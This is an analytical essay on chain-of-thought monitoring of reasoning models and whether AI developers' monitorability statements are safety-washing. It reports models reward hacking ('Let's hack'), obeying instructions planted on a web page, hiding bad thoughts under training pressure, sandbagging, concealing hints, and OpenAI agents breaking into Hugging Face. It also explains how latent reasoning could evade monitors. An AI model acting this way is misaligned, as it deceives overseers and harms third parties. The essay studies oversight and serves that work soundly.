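# Are AI Developers' Statements on Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Safety-Washing?

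## Reading a model's reasoning, and why that ability can be lost

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that some AI models write for themselves before they act or answer. Most of it is in ordinary language, so people and other software can read it, and many AI safety researchers regard reading it as one of the few practical ways to learn what a capable model is about to do. In July 2025, 41 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a position paper asking AI developers to take care not to lose this ability. Developers have since made their own statements about it, nearly all hedged and voluntary. Whether such statements restrain anyone or mainly protect reputations (the charge of "safety-washing") depends partly on technical matters, above all on what a developer must give up to keep its models' reasoning readable.

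### Reasoning models and their monitors

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By 2022 researchers had noticed that models solve harder problems when the prompt asks them to show their working first. Reasoning models learn to do this habitually through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an early version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training on human demonstrations. It rewarded correct answers and a fixed format, and put no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

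A model's reasoning is interesting for safety because nobody grades it. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that training steadily pushes a model's ordinary output to look helpful and harmless. When the reward depends only on the result, most of that pressure doesn't apply to the chain of thought, so it may contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as a plan to cheat.

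A CoT monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads the chain of thought along with other information and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or have someone look more closely. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which the signs were obvious. Models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack", and a model that had fallen for instructions planted on a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. The transfer alone would have given a reviewer less evidence of the problem. Developers combine such monitors with other safeguards; OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

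### Monitorability is not faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can check this directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Monitorability is a more modest property, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone or relied on a particular hint. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model.

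A chain of thought can help predict what a model will do even if it leaves out most of the model's reasoning. OpenAI ran 13 evaluations across 24 test environments, and in almost every setting a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. The exception OpenAI singles out is a test of sycophancy (bending an answer to please the user), where monitorability was very low. A written plan to sabotage a task is good evidence of trouble, but a clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have done the relevant reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues warn against "a false sense of safety" for this reason.

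One common test measures monitorability by adding an influence, such as a hint, to the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. Then at least half of its correct answers with the hint depend on it, since (80 − 40) / 80 = 0.5. If the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in only 30% of those correct answers, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Scores are capped at 1, which means that the chain of thought acknowledges the hint at least as often as the calculation requires. The test cannot identify which individual answers the hint produced, so it measures monitorability only across a set of answers.

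### Why the text reveals anything

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect chains of thought to be monitorable, and they call them necessity and propensity.

On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out some of its reasoning because of how the transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model, and produces one token at the top. It then starts again from the bottom with that token added to the text. Later passes can use what the lower layers worked out earlier, but a result from the upper layers can get back to the bottom only as a written token. So a calculation with more successive steps than the stack has layers must at some point go through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

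A model could in principle use words as a private code, so people may not be able to understand what it writes. Korbak and colleagues rely here on the observation that present models learned from vast amounts of human text and by default use words much as people do. Emmons and colleagues offer some support. They had a language model grade the reasoning behind five models' correct answers on difficult benchmarks for whether a person could follow it and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Averages on both scales were above 95%, but they say these grades do not test a model that is trying to evade a monitor.

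Even when a model needs a chain of thought to solve a problem, it may leave out the part a monitor cares about. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on problems so hard that the models had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without a chain of thought. In a medical diagnosis task, they measured how much the patient's sex and one clinical attribute shifted the result. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the chain of thought almost never mentioned either. Their explanation is that a model may need to write out the difficult part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, and can then account for a simple factor in a single pass. They expect monitoring to become reliable again where the misbehaviour itself takes many consecutive steps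 of reasoning, but they have not tested this. The usefulness of monitoring against the gravest harms may therefore depend largely on whether those harms need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them probably do, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, but call the general question open.

Propensity is a weaker reason than necessity. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without it, and monitors can use what they write. But a change in training could remove this tendency, even if the model's design stayed the same. As Korbak and colleagues concede, it is also unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on necessity and how much on propensity, which makes it hard to judge whether that success will last.

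### Four ways to lose it

The position paper names four developments that could make chains of thought less informative, one of which is drift away from readable language. Older training methods kept models close to human language because people wrote or rated nearly all the material. Reinforcement learning on results rewards any string of tokens that helps to reach the right answer, whether or not anyone can read it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1-Zero, its successor R1 and another model, QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before returning to coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more legible, so strong reasoning does not have to make chains of thought unreadable. OpenAI tracked two of its own large training runs and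 found no material loss of monitorability, but two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI does not rule out a loss at much larger scale.

A developer can also reward the reasoning directly, for example for being short or for containing nothing offensive. The model may then learn to produce reasoning that merely looks right. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI reported that penalizing a model for bad thoughts can lead it to hide them. Korbak and colleagues cite that work in warning against such rewards, but do not want to rule them out, because shaping the reasoning might also make a model behave better.

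Indirect pressure is harder to notice. The same parameters partly produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers can also change its reasoning. If the people who rate answers can see the chain of thought, it may influence their ratings, which then affect later rewards. A developer that uses a monitor to find and fix loopholes in its training tasks may, over several rounds of training, select for models that look for loopholes in ways the monitor misses. OpenAI adds limits on the length of reasoning, which give a model an incentive to write less of it. A company can therefore truthfully say that it never rewards the chain of thought while still putting optimization pressure on it.

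The fourth danger is a change of architecture. In latent reasoning a model works through a problem in its internal numerical states and never writes those steps as text. The version that matters most for the present dispute is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it works as follows:

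1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into long lists of numbers.
2. A core of four layers takes those numbers together with a working state, which starts out random, and produces an updated state.
3. The core runs again on the updated state and the original input, and repeats this as often as the operator chooses.
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into a token.

With 32 rounds, the model's eight layers perform as much computation as 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. All the intermediate results are lists of numbers that nobody can currently read with any confidence.

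A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between written tokens. The theoretical paper *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which each written token stands for a run of consecutive steps, and the intermediate steps stay inside the model. Its suggestions about practical reasoning models are conjectures with no experimental support. Developers can also increase the computation between tokens by adding ordinary layers. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out in September 2026 that a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times has a depth of eight, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model. Monitoring therefore depends on how much computation fits between tokens, however the developer arranged it.

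The experimental evidence is thin and mixed. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops in two small open models. They planted hints in the questions and, in some trials, told the models to conceal them. Under that instruction, raising the smaller model's loops from the default four to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. On five of the eight tasks, the score barely changed. The looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) also gives reason not to be alarmed by every unusual design. It found that a model that drafts whole blocks of text at once was about as monitorable as its conventional counterpart, perhaps because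 it still writes the blocks one after another. Neither study establishes what happens in a far larger model with many more loops.

### What readable reasoning costs

Keeping a chain of thought readable can make a model slightly worse. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and found that this slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred text they could read.

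OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for a related tradeoff. A developer can often choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be comparably capable and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power for each answer. If the developer holds computing power fixed, it gives up some capability instead. OpenAI described that loss as small and wrote that accepting this tradeoff may become necessary as models take on higher-stakes work. Restoring lost monitorability can also take extra work. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose chains of thought had been deliberately degraded, but doing so required an additional stage of training.

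Changing a model's architecture could bring large savings. Geiping and colleagues call it wasteful to force compute-heavy internal reasoning through one written token at a time, and claim that recurrent depth needs less memory than long chains of thought. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched conventional ones of up to 12 billion on a wide range of benchmarks. Both claims come from the models' developers, and the models are small. The gains may also be smaller for the largest models because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, a looped layer reuses knowledge the model already has, whereas a real additional layer has room for more.

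Even so, the design has commercial appeal. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, argued in September 2026 that models could be more powerful and cheaper to run if they disclosed less of their working, and that OpenAI had pursued this advantage with GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth. If the column is right about the gains, a developer that rejects recurrent depth to keep its models monitorable gives up capability and savings that its competitors can still get.

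## What the 2025 paper asks for and what developers have promised

Keeping a model's reasoning readable may require giving up some capability, and developers have publicly agreed to give up less than one might expect. The position paper and the company statements that followed it are fairly specific about measuring monitorability and reporting the results, but much vaguer about what happens when monitorability conflicts with something else a developer wants.

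### Who wrote the position paper

Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in them, share first authorship. The three senior authors are Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. Of the 41 authors, 22 worked at those three companies (eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic) and six at the UK institute. Meta, Amazon, the coding start-up Magic and the data company Scale AI had one author each, and the remaining nine came from universities and research groups.

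Some of the authors are senior enough to influence what their companies build. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind. The paper also lists four "expert endorsers": Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence Inc. Schulman and Sutskever both co-founded OpenAI and later left for rival companies.

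Nobody on the list gave xAI, Microsoft or a Chinese developer as an affiliation. This doesn't show that anyone there refused to sign, since the paper does not record whom the organisers approached. But a company that accepts a competitive disadvantage will want to know whether its competitors accept it too, and for several important competitors it doesn't have even an individual employee's signature as evidence.

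According to a note on its first page, the paper gives the views of its individual authors and "not necessarily of their affiliated institutions". It is therefore a mistake to describe it as a call by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six OpenAI employees are among the authors, but the company would not break any promise by ignoring every recommendation in the paper.

### What the authors recommend

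In the abstract, Korbak and colleagues recommend that frontier developers (those building the most capable models) "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability". Their three later recommendations to developers are similarly mild, and each is weaker than its heading suggests.

The first is to develop evaluations of monitorability. Developers and "the broader research community" should "prototype and converge on" standard tests that reveal when chains of thought are monitorable enough. Suggested tests include having another model grade how readable the reasoning is, measuring how much a model can work out without writing anything down, altering a chain of thought to see whether the answer changes, and letting a monitor try to catch a misbehaving agent. This request has no escape clause, but because the whole field shares the task, no particular developer fails if the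 tests never appear.

The second request is that, once credible evaluations exist, developers run them periodically and publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They should continue "unless and until such evaluations demonstrably lack safety value for their specific use cases". Under this wording, a developer may stop reporting, but it should be able to show that the tests are useless to it. Outsiders can check compliance by reading the system card.

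Only the third recommendation could require a developer to give something up. Its heading is "use monitorability scores in training and deployment decisions", but in the text below it developers "should consider" such scores alongside other evaluations and then make a "holistic" assessment of risk, which also includes how well the monitors perform and how inclined the model is to misbehave. A developer that considered a very bad score and released the model anyway would have done what the text recommends, and only a developer that never looked at the scores would clearly have ignored it.

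Korbak and colleagues give three examples of decisions that a developer might make:

- It "might consider whether to proceed" with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and then document the decision in the system card if it deploys the model.
- If monitorability falls during training, it "might prefer" to use an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the decline.
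- If rewarding the reasoning itself made a model dramatically better aligned (more reliably inclined to do what people intend) and only slightly less monitorable, it "might decide" that the loss is justified.

The first example anticipates the dispute over latent reasoning. It does not tell developers to avoid such designs, only to think before adopting them and to document their decision if they go ahead. The duty to document applies only if the model is deployed, so a developer that kept the model for its own research would arguably have no obligation to the public.

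In the last example, the authors accept a loss of monitorability in advance. They warn in their section on limitations that "firm commitments" to protect chains of thought in their present form might rule out better safety methods, though they call this "far from clear". The paper is therefore not evidence of a pledge to preserve readable reasoning.

The 2025 paper also sets no score that a model must reach. It says that it is unclear how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given setting, and that a monitor's accuracy alone does not determine this. A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful if the developer can easily get another answer from the model, while a more accurate one may fail against a model that is trying to evade it. This is a reasonable account of the science in mid-2025, but it means that the recommendations would not oblige a developer to hold back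 a model, however poor its results.

Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show chains of thought to the public. Doing so would let users spot and report problems, but it would also put pressure on developers to train the reasoning to look safe. Outsiders who want to know whether a company's models still produce readable reasoning may therefore have to rely on what the company reports.

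### The first company plan and the industry's norms

The position paper recommends what others should do. A company writing about its own conduct can describe what it does now (a stated practice), what it is trying to do (a stated aim), or what it will do (a promise). The company could describe its practice falsely or break a promise, but it is hard to fault it over a stated aim, because it may have sincerely tried and failed.

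OpenAI's statement of December 2025, published with its monitorability evaluations, consists mostly of aims. OpenAI wrote that it wants monitorability "to hold up" as models grow, and called on researchers across the industry to preserve it "as long as possible". It also announced a "plan" to expand the evaluations and use them "to inform future modeling and data decisions", which would only require OpenAI to consider the results. OpenAI called it "of utmost importance to understand how and when we may lose monitorability", but this is a research goal and does not imply that OpenAI would give anything up to prevent the loss.

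In the same post, OpenAI wrote that chains of thought should be informative because reinforcement learning teaches a model to treat them as "a private space" where it can think what it likes without punishment. This is also a claim about how OpenAI trains its models, and it would be false of any training run in which the reasoning was scored.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January, recommends four "industry norms" on monitorability. It names no company and carries no signatures, so it does not commit Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta to following them.

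Two of the norms resemble the position paper's recommendations. Once standard evaluations exist, developers should run them and report the results "as appropriate". This condition is looser than the one Korbak and colleagues set, because a developer no longer has to show that the tests lack value before it stops. Developers should also use monitorability scores "to guide decisions across algorithms, data, and architectures". The Forum's example is a company that "might choose not to use" an algorithmic change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Few people would find that choice difficult, but a developer is more likely to face a change that makes its model much more capable or much cheaper to run, and the example doesn't cover that case.

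The other two norms go further than the position paper. Under them, developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and where appropriate should avoid training them for any purpose "other than producing better outputs and actions". That wording still permits a good deal of training. A developer that rewarded valid reasoning steps because they led to better answers would be shaping the chain of thought directly while staying within the norm.

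The Forum also says that, all else equal, developers should prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning. This preference should last until interpretability methods, which try to read a model's internal states, "can provide similar levels of insight". Until then, developers should count the harm to monitoring as "a significant con" of latent reasoning. The Forum is firmer on this point than Korbak and colleagues, who only suggested that developers might consider whether to proceed with such a design. But developers become interested in latent reasoning because they expect it to improve performance or reduce costs, and the "all else equal" condition excludes those cases. The Forum adds that several of its recommendations are "one consideration among many" and that other considerations may override them. Its example, which the position paper also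 uses, is that training on the reasoning might turn out to make models safer.

Like the position paper, the brief does not recommend that developers publish their models' chains of thought, and its reason is similar. The Forum worries that developers would feel pressure to sanitize chains of thought that the public could read.

### A commitment and an aim

The firmest language comes from OpenAI, which announced when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking in early 2026 that it was "going to start reporting" CoT controllability alongside monitorability in the system cards of future frontier models. Controllability is a model's ability to change what its chain of thought says when told to. In one test, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't follow such an instruction would probably also struggle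 to hide a plan from a monitor. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking's system card was the first to include the measure, and the model complied in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters.

OpenAI made this promise without conditions. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has kept it by looking for the number in new system cards. The promise covers only reporting, so OpenAI could keep it even if the number got worse.

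The same sentence ends by referring to OpenAI's "ongoing commitment to not applying optimization pressure directly" to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. This commitment is stronger because it concerns how OpenAI trains the models. The word "directly" leaves out indirect pressure, but the commitment as worded allows no exceptions for direct pressure.

A few weeks later, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a post of 23 April on OpenAI's alignment blog, that "we aim to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". The earlier commitment is now an aim, and it covers only strong pressure, which they do not define. A small reward for brief reasoning would arguably break the earlier commitment but might well be compatible with the aim.

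It is unclear how much the difference in wording means. Neither post explains it, and it probably doesn't reflect a disagreement between departments, because three people, including Baker, co-authored both posts. They may not have chosen their words as carefully as they would in a legal document. But if someone tries to hold OpenAI to its position, the company can point to the weaker of the two versions.

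The two versions also differ in how they apply to accidents, because doing something by mistake breaks a commitment not to do it but is consistent with having aimed to avoid it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's own account of training runs in which automated graders accidentally saw chains of thought.

Anthropic has also disclosed mistakes of this kind. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos, in which the company said it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the system card for Opus 4.6 had already reported an earlier, smaller one. Calling the exposure accidental implies that Anthropic meant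 to keep the reasoning away from the reward function, which is some evidence of an internal rule. These admissions don't commit Anthropic to following that rule for future models, but they give outsiders a record of when it failed, which most promises don't.

### The promise to report, and its condition

The April post also contains OpenAI's most explicit promise on monitorability. "As long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer in our AGI safety strategy," Guan and colleagues write, "we will report results" in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for the highly capable systems it is trying to build.)

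"We will report" is a plain promise, but it applies only while monitorability remains an important part of OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI decides whether that is still true, and the promise doesn't commit it to announcing a change. If a system card appeared without the results, a reader couldn't tell from the card whether OpenAI had broken its word or had quietly stopped regarding monitorability as important. Korbak and colleagues would let a developer stop only when the tests demonstrably lacked safety value, whereas OpenAI's condition would let it stop because its plans had changed. Plans are most likely to change when a new model turns out to be hard to monitor, which is also when the public would most want to see the results.

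Besides making a promise in April, OpenAI added results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3 to system cards it had already published, and it released most of the test data and the scoring code. Other researchers can therefore examine the method and other developers can adopt it, but they can apply the tests only to models whose chains of thought they can read. OpenAI also left out some tests that rely on private or restricted data.

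Results also depend on which problems a developer excludes. In the tests that add a hint or other influence to the prompt, OpenAI takes 30 samples of each problem with the influence and 30 without, and estimates the effect from the difference. The score makes sense only where the effect is positive, because otherwise there is nothing for the monitor to detect. But when an influence does nothing, chance will produce a positive estimate about half the time, and OpenAI's original method kept all of those problems in the calculation.

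In their new method, Guan and colleagues use 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, meaning more than 1.96 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). They calculate the score from the remaining 40%, so that a chance fluctuation in the first group cannot also inflate the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, they report no score for that test.

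The new method changed an earlier OpenAI finding that monitorability appeared to fall late in a large training run, as measured by a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It excludes the results from about step 600 onwards, because by then the model was hardly sandbagging and a monitor had little to catch. OpenAI's researchers read samples from before and after the drop, and these supported this explanation. The correction looks sound, and OpenAI published its reasoning. It shows that a result can be missing for a legitimate reason, and that outsiders need the exclusion rules as well as the system card to judge whether OpenAI has reported what it said it would.

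### Monitoring rules after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. From August onwards, OpenAI described its monitoring in much more detail. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it requires its new monitoring system whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It extended the requirement to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI admits that its earlier monitoring had not covered all such work.

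The system's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its "available reasoning". If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the responsible teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This stated practice is far more concrete than anything in the position paper.

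The August post covers the use of chains of thought but not their preservation. OpenAI could run this system over every model it trains while the reasoning became steadily less informative. The phrase "available reasoning" covers a model that writes down very little, and detectors that read internal activity don't need written reasoning. Readers can learn from the post whether OpenAI monitors its models, but not whether it would give up a better model to keep the reasoning readable.

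The guidelines on safety cases that OpenAI published in late September come closer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and the aviation and nuclear power industries use them. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The blogger thezvi lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the guidelines' headings in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

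This improves on the April wording in one respect. A grader that cannot see the reasoning cannot reward it, so nobody has to decide how much pressure counts as strong. An engineer can build that separation into the software, and an auditor with access could test it. However, the rule as The Indian Express reports it covers only automated graders, not human raters. The separation also would not remove indirect pressure.

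It is less clear how far OpenAI has bound itself. In its guidelines, OpenAI writes that its graders "should" not see chains of thought, which is weaker than stating that they do not. It calls the guidelines "best practices" that it expects to evolve, and describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards". OpenAI says the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the deployment of models inside or outside the company. Thezvi thought OpenAI was trying to implement the guidelines and that doing so in full would be a large improvement. He also noted that they require senior approval for training runs and public disclosure afterwards, which would at least leave a record.

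By November OpenAI was describing monitorability testing as routine. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), "We evaluate monitorability during training and before deployment," and added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This practice is better than testing only at the end, because a developer that notices a decline during training can still go back to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI doesn't specify in that sentence what decline would make it do so.

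### Outside assessors and a proposed limit

Outsiders could not verify most of these practices from published documents, but a few may soon be able to examine them inside OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to assess four claims, including that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", which is close to the question a CoT monitor is supposed to answer. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

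The agreement limits what those reports can contain. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Outside readers should therefore learn whether Apollo was satisfied, but they may not learn why. Thezvi welcomed the assessments but argued that they fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

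In the most ambitious but least binding text, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki had called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each step.

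OpenAI proposes that poor monitorability should stop a developer from building a more capable model, an idea that appears in neither the position paper nor the Forum's brief. The limit would apply to all developers, and OpenAI argues for common standards partly because they would spare cautious companies a competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not imply that OpenAI would observe the limit if other developers did not. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

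The measurements are also unsettled. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable by reasoning better without moving towards the threshold. A developer might also satisfy a requirement to "monitor behaviour" with detectors that read internal activity, even if its models no longer wrote down their reasoning, so even a binding version of the proposal might not protect the chain of thought.

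The table sorts the texts by the strength of the obligation. If a post contains both an aim and a promise, each has its own row.

| Text | Kind of statement | Who is bound | To do what | Conditions | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | Recommendation by researchers | Nobody | Develop tests, publish results, consider scores in decisions | Credible tests exist; reporting may stop if they "demonstrably lack safety value" | System cards show the results; nothing shows whether a developer really considered them |
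| OpenAI, December 2025 | Stated aim | OpenAI, loosely | Use monitorability tests to "inform" modelling and data decisions | None stated | Only if OpenAI explains particular decisions |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Recommendation by an industry body | Nobody | Report scores, avoid cosmetic training of the reasoning, prefer designs that need a written chain of thought | "All else equal", "as appropriate"; other considerations may override several norms | System cards and disclosures about architecture |
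| OpenAI, early 2026, on reporting | Promise | OpenAI | Report CoT controllability in the system cards of frontier models | None stated | Look for the score in each new card |
| OpenAI, early 2026, on training | Promise ("ongoing commitment") | OpenAI | Put no direct optimization pressure on the CoT | Frontier reasoning models only; indirect pressure falls outside it | Only through OpenAI's own disclosures or an assessor with access |
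| Guan and colleagues, April 2026, on training | Stated aim | OpenAI, loosely | Avoid "strong" direct optimization pressure | "Strong" has no definition | As above, and even an assessor would have to decide what "strong" means |
| Guan and colleagues, April 2026, on reporting | Promise | OpenAI | Report monitorability results in the system cards of frontier reasoning models | Only while monitorability remains "an important layer" in OpenAI's strategy | Look for the results; a gap could mean a breach or a change of strategy |
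| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stated practice | OpenAI, under its own internal rule | Monitor training and evaluations that involve tools | Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; wider coverage for Astra | Incident reports or an assessor with access |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, September 2026, as The Indian Express reports them | Stated aim | OpenAI, loosely | Keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders | Reinforcement learning only; OpenAI expects the guidelines to change | An assessor could inspect the training software; the public would depend on later disclosures |
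| OpenAI, November 2026 | Stated practice | OpenAI, by its own description | Evaluate monitorability during training and before deployment | No minimum score stated | System cards show final results; checks during training need inside access |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026, as Anews reports it | Proposal for common rules | Nobody yet | Show that monitoring is reliable before crossing a capability threshold | Other developers agree; enforcement remains open | Not yet possible, since no agreed test or enforcer exists |

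## What safety-washing means, and the charge premise by premise

Several of the statements on monitorability leave a developer free to do almost anything. Whether that makes them safety-washing depends on what the term means, and people apply it to everything from outright lies to promises they find too weak. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which has a longer history and a large academic literature.

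### From hotel towels to AI safety

According to Small Planet Institute's *Greenwashing*, the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the term "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay about a hotel in Fiji. A sign there asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. This would also save money for the hotel, which was expanding into the island's sensitive ecosystems. Westerveld objected to the sign as a token gesture that masked a larger harm, an objection that could hold even if everything on the sign was true.

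Companies have since moved from signs and packaging to promises. The Erb Institute's *Are companies' ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?* summarizes work by Wren Montgomery, Thomas Lyon and Julian Barg on corporate pledges about carbon emissions and environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The three researchers use "futurewashing" for pledges of "future action that may never arrive". A net zero pledge is hard to check because it is a long-term promise rather than a claim about present performance. Much of what developers have written about monitorability also concerns the future.

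Critics of the technology industry adapted the term during the debate over AI ethics. In April 2019 the European Commission published ethics guidelines drafted by a group of 52 experts. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, and a colleague had listed things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, such as research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Industry representatives, who with their lobbyists made up half the group, pressed to remove the term "red lines", and the final version refers to "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Metzinger calls it "ethics washing" when companies engage in ethical debate to delay or prevent legislation. Yet in a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he describes the guidelines both as "a compromise of which I am not proud" and as the best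 in the world on their subject. So someone can think a text is the best available and still suspect that companies will use it to delay something stronger.

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed a similar word for making oneself or one's projects look more useful to AI alignment than they are. His example was a company that planned to train AI models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl may have popularized the word rather than invented it, since one commenter remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. *Beware safety-washing*, a blog post drafted independently of Scholl's, applies the idea to companies that mislead people into thinking their products are safe or that safety is a high priority for them. It lists several tactics, such as publicizing a safety team without giving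 it much power.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighted to best capture how the models differed. They then measured how closely the models' rankings on safety benchmarks matched their rankings on that score. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 81.2%. A developer could therefore train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and advertise the result as a safety improvement. On a test of sycophancy, by contrast, the correlation was −66.8%, so the more capable models generally did worse.

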